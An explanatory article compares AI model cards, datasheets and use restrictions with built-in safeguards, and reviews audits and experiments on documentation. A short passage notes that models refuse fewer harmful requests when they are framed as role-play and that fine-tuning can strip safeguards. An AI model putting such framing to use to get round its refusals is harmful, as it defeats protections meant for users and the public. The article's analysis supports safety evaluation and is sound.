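# Model Cards and Use Restrictions Versus Built-in Safeguards Against AI Harms

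## What are model cards, datasheets, use restrictions and built-in safeguards?

When AI developers foresee that a model could do harm, they can respond with written statements or technical measures. The written statements include model cards, which are short documents about a trained model, datasheets, which do the same job for a dataset, and use restrictions, which forbid or discourage certain uses. The technical measures are called built-in safeguards. They are part of the model or the service around it, and they make a harmful use harder whatever the user has agreed to. Most large developers use both approaches. People disagree about how far written statements can substitute for built-in safeguards.

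Voice cloning illustrates the choice. A cloning program takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new speech in the same voice, which is useful for narration and audio editing. It also lets a fraudster pose as a relative in trouble. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reported one such case. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Voice cloning was only one of the methods behind that total, but a company that releases a cloning program will almost certainly foresee this harm.

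Such a company could describe the risk in a document, forbid cloning without consent, or build in a safeguard that makes it harder. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* compared six services, which differed mainly in how far they went beyond forbidding misuse. Four only asked users to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A fifth, Descript, required a recording of a specific consent statement. A liar can tick a box with one click, but the recorded statement is hard to fake without the speaker's help. NBC Miami noted, however, that a clone from another service could supply it.

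### The original model card and datasheet

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* to address a different problem, that models can perform well on average but badly for some groups of people. In one of their examples, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. These errors came to light only after release, when the people affected complained, because developers published very little about how well their models performed, either overall or for particular groups.

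"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections. The first two describe the model and what it is for. The next five cover factors, metrics, the data for testing and for training, and quantitative analyses. The card ends with a section on ethics and one for any remaining warnings and advice. Factors are things that might change performance, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera, or the lighting. The quantitative analyses give test results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. The combinations matter because a face detector can have acceptable results for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall, but still fail on darker-skinned women.

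A worked example in the paper concerns a model that detects smiles in photographs. Two of its error measures were:

- the false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), which is the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong
- the false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), which is the share of real smiles that the model misses

Here TP counts correct "smiling" predictions, FP counts incorrect ones, and FN counts missed smiles. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, while men overall had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might suit an app that picks out fun moments, and that further training on pictures of older men might even out the results. So they expected the measurements to help people both choose suitable uses for the model and fix it.

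The card has a field for out-of-scope uses, meaning uses that the developer did not build or test the model for, or thinks nobody should attempt. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the field. The stated aim was to reduce use in "contexts for which they are not well suited", but the sample entries are mild. One is that the model should not be used on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Another field is for the risk mitigations the developers used, which makes the card a place to report safeguards rather than a safeguard in itself. In the paper, the card comes after a careful review has found that a model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its foreseeable risks. The paper acknowledges that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and calls the format "one transparency tool among many", alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

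The datasheet came slightly earlier than the model card and shares an author, Timnit Gebru. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet for data is a list of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question is whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

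"Datasheets for Datasets" addresses both the people who use a dataset and the people who create it. Users need enough information to choose well and "avoid unintentional misuse". Creators should read the questions before collecting any data, so that the answers can still change what they do. For that reason, the paper opposes automating the process and words its questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. It also acknowledges that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and that no creator can anticipate every use or misuse.

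The analogy with electronics is limited because a capacitor's datasheet relies on international standards for how manufacturers make and test the part. Machine learning adopted the datasheet without such standards, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves observed that the field had no standard stress tests.

An early draft of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which product teams at two technology companies tended to avoid answering. Gebru and colleagues therefore deleted the section and spread its questions among the others. The model card kept its ethics section, near the end. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest in *Model Cards Revisited* that the section's position and vagueness may explain why published cards often include little about ethics.

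Both formats still have support. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security questions to the datasheet, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries.

### From model card to system card

A model usually reaches people as one part of a product. Meta gave this as its reason for introducing a new format in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). The same kind of image classifier might flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, and a card about the classifier alone would not show the difference. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the accompanying paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), proposed documenting a system's components, how they interact, and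 how data moves between them. Meta's first example explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed.

OpenAI extended the format to cover misuse. Its 2022 document on the image generator DALL·E 2, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, described potential risks and the company's mitigations. By 2026, system cards mainly covered risks and mitigations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research and the model's own behaviour, as well as bias and user wellbeing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

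*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google prefers the term "model card", while Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. A model card may be anything from a hobbyist's page of notes to a company's account of its safety testing.

### Use restrictions and safeguards

An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of prohibited uses. It binds users only if it is part of a contract or licence. A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, grants broad rights to a model but forbids listed uses, and it requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. A developer can also discourage a use in the model card without prohibiting it in a contract or licence.

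Built-in safeguards act at different points between the training data and the finished output. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several that work together in one image generator, and voice products have others.

- Data filtering removes material before training, so that the model learns less of what the harmful use requires. OpenAI filtered out the most explicit sexual and violent images.
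- Trained refusals are a habit of declining certain requests, which developers instil during training.
- Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or outputs and block those that break the rules. Blocklists do a cruder version of this with fixed words and names.
- Prompt rewriting alters a request before the model acts on it, for instance by taking out the name of a public figure.
- Marking leaves the output possible but easier to recognise. Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice adds a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, and a watermark.
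- Removing or withholding a component takes away something the harmful use needs. For a later version of the speech model, the *VibeVoice* code repository gives deepfake risk as one reason for the form in which the developers supply voice prompts, the samples that the model imitates.
- Access checks make users show something before they get a capability, such as a speaker's recorded consent or proof of who they are.

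OpenAI's handling of real people's likenesses shows how a developer arrives at such a combination. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, it analysed more than 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images containing public figures, some of whom the user had not named. OpenAI then added refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier that removes such images after the model has made them. A rule against depicting public figures could not have prevented the unrequested images, since those users did not intend to break it.

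### Who is using the model, and where it runs

Out-of-scope lists often mix harmful uses with uses the model doesn't support. The Hugging Face page *vibevoice-models* reproduces Microsoft's list for VibeVoice, which includes impersonating someone without recorded consent as well as generating speech in languages other than English and Chinese.

Someone who tries the model in Portuguese is making an unsuitable use of it in good faith. The result will probably be poor, and a sentence in the card may be enough to prevent the attempt. A person who clones a stranger's voice for a ransom call is misusing the model deliberately and already knows that this is wrong, so they learn nothing from the same list. A prohibition affects that person only if it is enforced, for example by a lawsuit, a closed account or a technical obstacle. Other people are merely careless, such as a prankster who has never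 thought about consent, and a plain rule may well stop some of them. The founding papers on cards and datasheets were written mostly with good-faith users in mind.

Where the model runs also matters. People can use a hosted model only through the servers of the developer or another provider, who can monitor their use and cut off their access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

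A developer that hosts its model can apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. A developer that publishes the weights cannot enforce that arrangement. The download does not include classifiers that run on the developer's servers. It does retain the effects of data filtering and refusal training, but a user can weaken these with further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. All six services that Consumer Reports tested ran on the companies' own websites, so the four that relied on a declaration could have checked more.

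### The dispute

Critics say that documents and prohibitions substitute for protection, since a company can publicly acknowledge a danger, forbid the harmful use, and ship the product unchanged. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, was quoted in eWeek as saying of the voice-cloning services that basic steps exist "but some companies aren’t taking them". Consumer Reports wants a technical check of the speaker's consent and firmer enforcement of consumer law. Critics can also cite safety engineering, which traditionally prefers removing a hazard through design to warning people about it.

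Defenders of model cards reply that many decisions about a model depend on circumstances its developer never sees. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a classifier that scores the toxicity of comments rules out fully automated moderation. The classifier cannot detect whether a human moderator looks at the score before a comment is removed, so the instruction has to reach the people who run the website. Safeguards can also block harmless uses that a written warning would not prevent. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's classifiers would continue to block some benign requests.

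*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. It identifies four ways documentation is supposed to help: informing people about risks and suitable uses, helping teams work together, prompting ethical reflection, and encouraging better development practice. It also finds that a lack of incentives, time and fit with everyday work often prevents these benefits.

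The two camps are largely talking about different users. The critics' best examples involve fraud, while the defenders' involve a buyer trying to choose sensibly. They do disagree about how documentation affects developers. If publishing a warning makes a company feel that it has dealt with the problem, the company will do less engineering to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen raise the opposite possibility, that writing down a risk leads a team to change its mind about how much mitigation is enough.

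## What do model cards say about risks and misuse?

Almost every popular open-weight model now comes with a model card, and most of those cards mention safety, but very few include a test result that another developer could act on.

The newest audit covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 498 of them (99.6%) had a card of some kind. Only 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, and the safety information was often buried in a general description of the model. Only about a fifth referred to an acceptable use policy.

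### Counting safety words

To see which risks the cards covered, Chae and colleagues searched them for words from a list based on a risk-management profile for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency. The list has twelve categories, such as privacy and harmful bias, and a card counts towards a category if it contains at least one of that category's words. Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

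Fewer than half of these cards probably discuss weapons of mass destruction. The CBRN keyword list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's reasoning capabilities counts. The information security list includes both "capabilities" and "availability". The list for obscene and abusive content includes "synthetic", which in model cards often describes machine-generated training data. An instruction to set up a Python environment would count as a mention of environmental impact.

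*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, measured how often this kind of search returns false matches. Gao and colleagues searched for ethics-related words and read a sample of the matching documents. Of the matching Hugging Face cards, 36.2% had nothing to do with ethics. "Private" was one of the worst words because it appeared in phrases such as "private dataset", and "bias" was sometimes a statistical term. Gao and colleagues dropped the two least reliable words and removed the remaining false matches by hand.

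Even correct matches are a poor measure of quality. One sentence warning that a model may produce violent, hateful, illegal or sexual output contains at least four of the listed words, while a careful table of failure rates for one kind of request might contain only one. Long cards also tend to have more matches than short ones. If the 75.2% figure comes from the same search, as the paper's description of its method suggests, it is closer to an upper limit on the share of cards that deal with safety than to an estimate of that share.

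The keyword counts are more useful for comparing developers, since the same flaws affect everyone's cards. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues also converted each card's text into numbers that placed similarly worded cards close together. Several developers' cards formed distinct clusters, so a card's wording seems to depend largely on its publisher's habits.

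A model's popularity was almost unrelated to the number of safety words in its card. Chae and colleagues fitted several lines and curves relating the two, and in each case downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in safety words (R² < 0.01). If users were choosing models partly for their safety documentation, one would expect a stronger relationship.

That result applies only within the top 500, where every model is popular. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites earlier work that rated Hugging Face cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded. The two findings are compatible, since well-known models tend to have better cards than obscure ones, but among well-known models, the more popular ones don't tend to have fuller cards.

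### Beyond the most popular models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of what the cards contain, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face. It is now mainly of historical interest, because its data date from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Based on a keyword search, 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

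Liang and colleagues then sorted the sentences in these sections by topic. In the section on uses, developers mostly explained what the model was for. Only 8.1% of the filled-in sections mentioned misapplications, which covered both malicious use and use in high-stakes situations the model was unsuited to.

Disclaimers were also rare overall but much more common in popular cards. They appeared in 11.6% of all filled-in limitations sections and in 89.2% of those among the top 100. Since most cards had no limitations section, only about 2% of all cards had a disclaimer, compared with roughly 35 of the top 100. Developers typically wrote that a model was "not intended for production" or that nobody should treat it as a clinical diagnostic tool. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers add these disclaimers because anyone can download and deploy a model from Hugging Face.

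The evaluation sections usually gave one overall score for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to break such scores down by group.

A model card can have a filled-in section on a subject that nobody thought about. Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and for about 85% of those, the text came from an automated tool that had also built the model. Gao and colleagues found that many projects had copied their ethics text word for word from other projects, and that 21 of the Hugging Face cards they analysed had ethics headings followed by a placeholder such as "More information needed".

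More recent counts across large numbers of models also find little information about risks. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked which fields of this inventory had any content for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. The safety risk assessment field had content for 9.8% of models, and the technical limitations field for 16.7%. These may be underestimates, because the study also recorded no intended uses for any model, which is implausible and probably reflects how it extracted the information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 159,000 models, 18% of which had any information about bias.

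All of these figures are below a fifth, compared with three-quarters in the 2026 audit of the top 500 models. Part of the gap is probably real, since large companies publish many of the most popular models and have staff to write cards. But part of it must come from differences in what was measured, because a card is much more likely to contain a single safety word than a section on limitations.

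### Warnings, examples and measurements

To find out how much detail the warnings contain, someone has to read them. Gao and colleagues began with 2,347 documents, mostly cards for the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023, plus cards and introductory "README" files from the code-sharing site GitHub. After filtering out irrelevant and duplicate texts, they read 265 and sorted what they found into six themes:

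- risks in the model's behaviour, such as biased, offensive or false output (49% of documents)
- permitted, out-of-scope and malicious uses (49%)
- ways to reduce the risks (43%)
- references to other material (32%)
- problems with the training data (28%)
- a remainder that included environmental impact and disclaimers of responsibility (39%)

These are percentages of documents that discussed ethics in the first place, so the figures for all cards would be much lower.

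Of the documents, 21% addressed deliberate misuse, usually in a few bullet points. These were most often about generating harmful or offensive content and less often about disinformation or invasions of privacy. Slightly more documents (27%) addressed out-of-scope uses. About half of those entries concerned critical tasks, such as decisions about someone's employment or education. Others left the user to assess the risks. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, lists as out of scope "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". This excludes very little, because any company can claim to have made an adequate assessment.

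Gao and colleagues also graded the level of detail. Among the documents that discussed risks in a model's behaviour, 75.3% only mentioned them briefly, 18.5% gave examples and 6.2% gave measured results. The last group was about eight documents out of 265. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the grading involved judgement, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to matter.

Even small projects can write detailed cards. The card for one classifier of toxic comments has a table of its performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. The card for ALBERT, an early language model, includes code that anyone can run to see how the model's predictions differ for men and women. But about 38% of the mentions of biased output didn't specify any kind of bias. Gao and colleagues thought these were of little help to software developers and worked more like disclaimers for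 the people who wrote them.

Just over a quarter of the documents also advised downstream developers on reducing risks, and only 34.7% of those gave a direction that someone could follow. The card for StableBeluga, a chat model, tells developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications", but doesn't suggest what to test. The card for CTRL, a text generator from Salesforce, recommends screening the model's inputs and outputs, which developers can implement.

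Few documents described safeguards that developers had already put in place. About 17% mentioned steps taken during development, mostly cleaning or selecting data, and 5% mentioned steps taken afterwards. For example, the card for Bark, a model that generates speech and other audio, says that its developer, Suno, also released a classifier to "detect Bark-generated audio with high accuracy". This is a real safeguard, but the card would be more useful if it gave the accuracy as a number.

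Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with published ethical guidelines. Previous studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones assessed the risks of using the model. Only one of the ten explained what its developers had done to make the model safer. Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and performance measures. The cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth.

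### What the largest companies disclose

Hugging Face hosts models from hobbyists and students as well as companies, so a lack of money and time may partly explain why model cards there are thin. The companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, don't have that excuse. The index covers everything a company makes public about its main model, including but not limited to the model card.

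*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for each piece of information it discloses in enough detail. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers used an AI agent to help gather public information on the other six. Two people scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

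The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Scores averaged 32% on the five indicators about risks and 37% on the five about mitigations, which are measures added after a model's initial training to reduce risks. Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on both sets.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
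| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of its mitigations | 8 |
| Which mitigation addresses which risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Results of tests of how well the mitigations work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can rerun | 1 |
| Mitigation tests that outsiders can rerun | 0 |

Every company published a list of forbidden uses, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their mitigations worked. All the companies except Midjourney reported tests of their models' capabilities, so they know how to run tests and report the results. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

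Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has weaknesses as a measure of safety documentation. It rewards disclosure whatever the content, so a company would earn a point for publishing evidence that its safeguards fail. The scores also don't show whether the disclosures are accurate. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect effort spent on the index. According to the paper, the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

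The average score also fell, from 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and 55 of the 100 were new. They present the drop as a decline in transparency, and some companies did stop publishing things they had once disclosed. The models the researchers scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also several generations old now.

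### Vague and usable statements

Chae and colleagues call the typical warning a "non-operational" safety claim. Their example is "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model, what failures they saw, or what made the failures more likely. They propose a "safety card" for open-weight models that would replace such warnings with reports of observed behaviour. One sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The card has separate rows for requests that are paraphrased, framed as role-play or built up over several turns. It also includes fields for the size of the test, who or what judged the answers, and the date.

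Here is an example of a completed entry, with invented figures. In March 2026, human graders tested this version of the model on 2,000 direct requests for harmful instructions, and it refused 95% of them. When the same requests were part of a role-play, it refused 70%.

Suppose a company wants to build a homework helper for teenagers and is choosing between two open-weight chat models. If both model cards warn that the model may generate harmful content, the company learns only what is true of practically every language model. It can't tell which model is safer or whether it needs an extra filter, so it has to run its own tests or launch without knowing. The warning may prompt a careful company to run those tests, but it doesn't explain how.

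The company can use the detailed entry to estimate how often the model will comply with harmful requests. If the service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day like those in the test, the model will comply with about 50 if they are all direct and about 300 if they are all role-play. The company can compare that with the other model's results. It might also add a classifier to screen requests, and it would know to test the classifier on role-play in particular. If it later trains the model further on school textbooks, it can repeat the test to see whether the refusal rate has dropped below 95%.

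A small test gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. Five failures in 100 requests are consistent with a true failure rate from about 2% to 11%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. With 100 failures in 2,000 requests, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. If a card reports only a 95% success rate, readers can't tell these cases apart.

The test conditions matter at least as much. A model's refusal rate for direct requests is a poor guide to how it handles disguised ones, and a result for one release may not hold after someone modifies the model. The proposed safety card therefore includes an instruction for downstream developers to test again after any further training. It also includes an entry for how much effort it takes to remove the model's safeguards.

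Another part of the form covers a model's "heritage", or the other models that influenced it. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the older one's patterns of refusal, and perhaps its blind spots. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose these links in any standard format. A company that chose a second model as a backup, in case the first had a weakness, might not realise that both had been influenced by the same older model.

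The full form has nine parts and dozens of boxes, and one objection is that developers will fill it with boilerplate or ignore it. Chae and colleagues concede that long disclosures can crowd out useful information, but argue that the form's readers are technically skilled, unlike shoppers reading a privacy notice. That seems right for the homework company, which has engineers and a reason to read the card. But someone who wants harmful instructions might take the 70% figure as a hint to try role-play.

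## Does documentation change what developers and users do?

In experiments, documentation has made engineers somewhat more likely to notice ethical problems and has helped readers understand an AI system faster. None of those experiments measured whether documentation reduced harm.

A document can't block a misuse, so it has to work by changing what somebody does. The four routes that Winecoff and Bogen identify all depend on this:

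- Informing users. A team that learns that the people in a dataset never consented to its collection can choose another one before training a model.
- Helping teams work together. Engineers, designers and lawyers get a common starting point. Many practitioners skim a document and then take their questions to a meeting.
- Prompting ethical reflection. A question about possible harms may make the person writing the document think about them, or the person reading it.
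- Improving development. Developers who have to justify their choices in writing may choose more carefully, and a problem is easier to fix properly before release than after.

This kind of collaboration mostly happens inside one organisation. A company that downloads a model from Hugging Face usually can't ask the original team what a vague sentence meant.

Winecoff and Bogen consider these theories compelling but found little evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. Only eight of the 37 formats they reviewed came with empirical findings about their use. Most of the others came with a completed example for a dataset or model, which shows that people can fill in the form but not that it helps. About half of the empirical studies were laboratory exercises.

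### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet prompts ethical reflection. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces and, later, recognise repeat offenders and flag suspicious behaviour. The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a sample of 171 photographs. About 89% showed people who appeared to be white, and 71% showed people who appeared to be men.

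Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. The datasheet stated that the data reflected the source website's users, who were mostly white and male, and that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication.

The engineers thought aloud as they worked, so Boyd could record any ethical concern they raised unprompted. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

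| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never mentioned an issue was also the only one who didn't open the datasheet.

The difference between 7 of 11 and 4 of 12 is large but uncertain. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big in their favour about 15% of the time (a one-sided Fisher's exact test). The engineers' comments make a real effect more believable. Four of the seven raised their first concern while reading the datasheet. Another engineer had been dismissing much of the document as irrelevant to the task, but on reading that nobody had analysed the impact on the people pictured, said, "now I'm starting to feel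 uncomfortable".

A datasheet can also reassure people. One engineer took its existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired", but still went on to read it critically. Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners worry that a list of ethical concerns might give people downstream a false sense of security.

All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually named a problem, most of them only in the interview. Boyd concludes that just asking developers about ethical issues could do a lot of good. The timing may have helped both groups notice problems, since the sessions were held in July 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, when race and policing were in the news.

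The engineers found it harder to decide what to do. Winecoff and Bogen summarize the experiment as showing that people struggled to form concrete plans with or without a datasheet. Several engineers worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it. When Boyd asked about the data, most suggested correcting the racial imbalance, but they disagreed about the target. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from every racial group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two engineers, one with a datasheet and one without, considered darkening the skin of people in the existing pictures.

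The datasheet may have helped engineers decide whether to replace the dataset altogether, since all four who considered doing so had one. But the exercise ended with a plan, so it didn't show whether the engineers would have carried it out or whether the shops' customers would have been any safer.

### Writing a model card

A developer who has to fill in a section on ethics might think about ethics for the first time, though often late in the process. Nunes (2021), in *Evaluating approaches for developers’ ethical reasoning and communication about Machine Learning models*, points out that a model card describes the finished model, while some other templates are meant to guide developers from the design stage onwards.

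In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) built DocML to encourage people to document models as they code. It is an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and points out any that are still empty. Sixteen people took part in a test, half of them using the tool. They first improved an incomplete card, then built a new model and updated the card to match.

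Bhat and colleagues told both groups about the model card format beforehand. Three of the eight people with the DocML tool added something about ethics, such as the fact that the model used race and ethnicity, compared with none of the eight without it. The result is fragile, because a technical fault prevented one of those three people from using the tool until the end of the second task.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues planted three errors in the card they handed out, so each group of eight people had 24 chances to correct an error. The group with the tool made nine corrections and the group without it made ten. The prompts may have led people to fill in a neglected section, but they didn't lead them to check the rest of the card.

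Bhat and colleagues compared what people wrote, not whether they changed their models. A developer can disclose that a model uses race without removing race from it. The disclosure is useful to a buyer who reads the card and has an alternative, but it doesn't help a person the model has already treated unfairly.

The card may also leave out concerns that its author had. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who played a developer working on a model for either loan applications or university admissions. The participants recorded ethical issues selectively. They were also reluctant to let the model act fully autonomously, and often relied on third parties to mediate between the model and the people it affected. That is a reasonable precaution if those third parties know they have the job and can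 do it, but otherwise the developer has identified a risk without making anyone in particular responsible for it.

### Reading a model card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and ethics a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand the card or know how to act on it. Six complained about jargon. One said that ethics statements were increasingly seen as a "cop-out" because readers learn from them only that there is some bias somewhere.

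Crisan and colleagues then built an interactive card. Readers could type in their own sentences to see the model's output, and compare its accuracy across groups, such as people of different races or genders. The card warned readers when a group was too small for a reliable result. This addressed a mistake made by one of the experts, who thought the model did well on one group before noticing how few examples there were.

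Of 20 analysts without formal training in the field, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. These ratings are probably slightly inflated, because everyone saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the interactive one from the researchers who had made it. Some people seem to have struggled with the standard card. According to Winecoff and Bogen, a significant proportion of the non-technical participants failed to identify the model's basic purpose. A reader who doesn't know what a model is for is unlikely to work out which uses are out of scope.

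A larger and more recent experiment measured performance as well as opinions. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report on the same system. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. The two systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each participant read the card for one system and the report for the other, and after each document wrote an email recommending or opposing the system.

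Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33, against 2.12 for those based on the report. With the card, compliance experts finished in about seven and a half minutes instead of ten, and members of the public in about five and a half instead of six and a half.

This is good evidence that people can use a short, well-designed document more easily than a long one, but weaker evidence that they make better decisions. Emails earned points for a clear recommendation supported by specific arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations, so a well-argued email in favour of a harmful system could get full marks. The card was organised under much the same headings, which made those arguments easy to find. Participants were also paid to read the document, whereas an ordinary developer can ignore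 it. One of Crisan and colleagues' experts asked how many people would read a whole card in advance when on the job.

### Adding cards to popular models

Alongside their survey of existing cards, Liang and colleagues ran a field experiment in which they added detailed cards to 42 models on Hugging Face and counted downloads. All 42 were among the site's 5,000 most-downloaded models and previously had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

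Hugging Face was growing quickly in late 2022, so downloads of the models with new cards might have risen anyway. To account for this, Liang and colleagues picked 92 similar models as controls and left those models' cards unchanged. They then used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in downloads for the models with new cards and subtracts the change for the controls over the same weeks. If downloads rose 10% for the models with new cards and 4% for the controls, the estimated effect of the cards would be six percentage points.

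The equation for this is:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the change, so that very popular models don't dominate the estimate. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls. P is 1 for the three weeks after the new cards went up and 0 for the three weeks before. The controls' downloads change by β₂, and those of the models with new cards change by β₂ + β₃. The difference, β₃, is the estimated effect of the cards. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards.

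Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got two different answers:

- In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%). The controls rose by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect.
- In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). The controls showed no significant change, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

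Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving (24 November 2022) fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday lull should have affected the controls too. The second batch had only 16 models, so an unrelated surge in one or two of them could account for much of the rise. Liang and colleagues themselves call for larger randomised studies.

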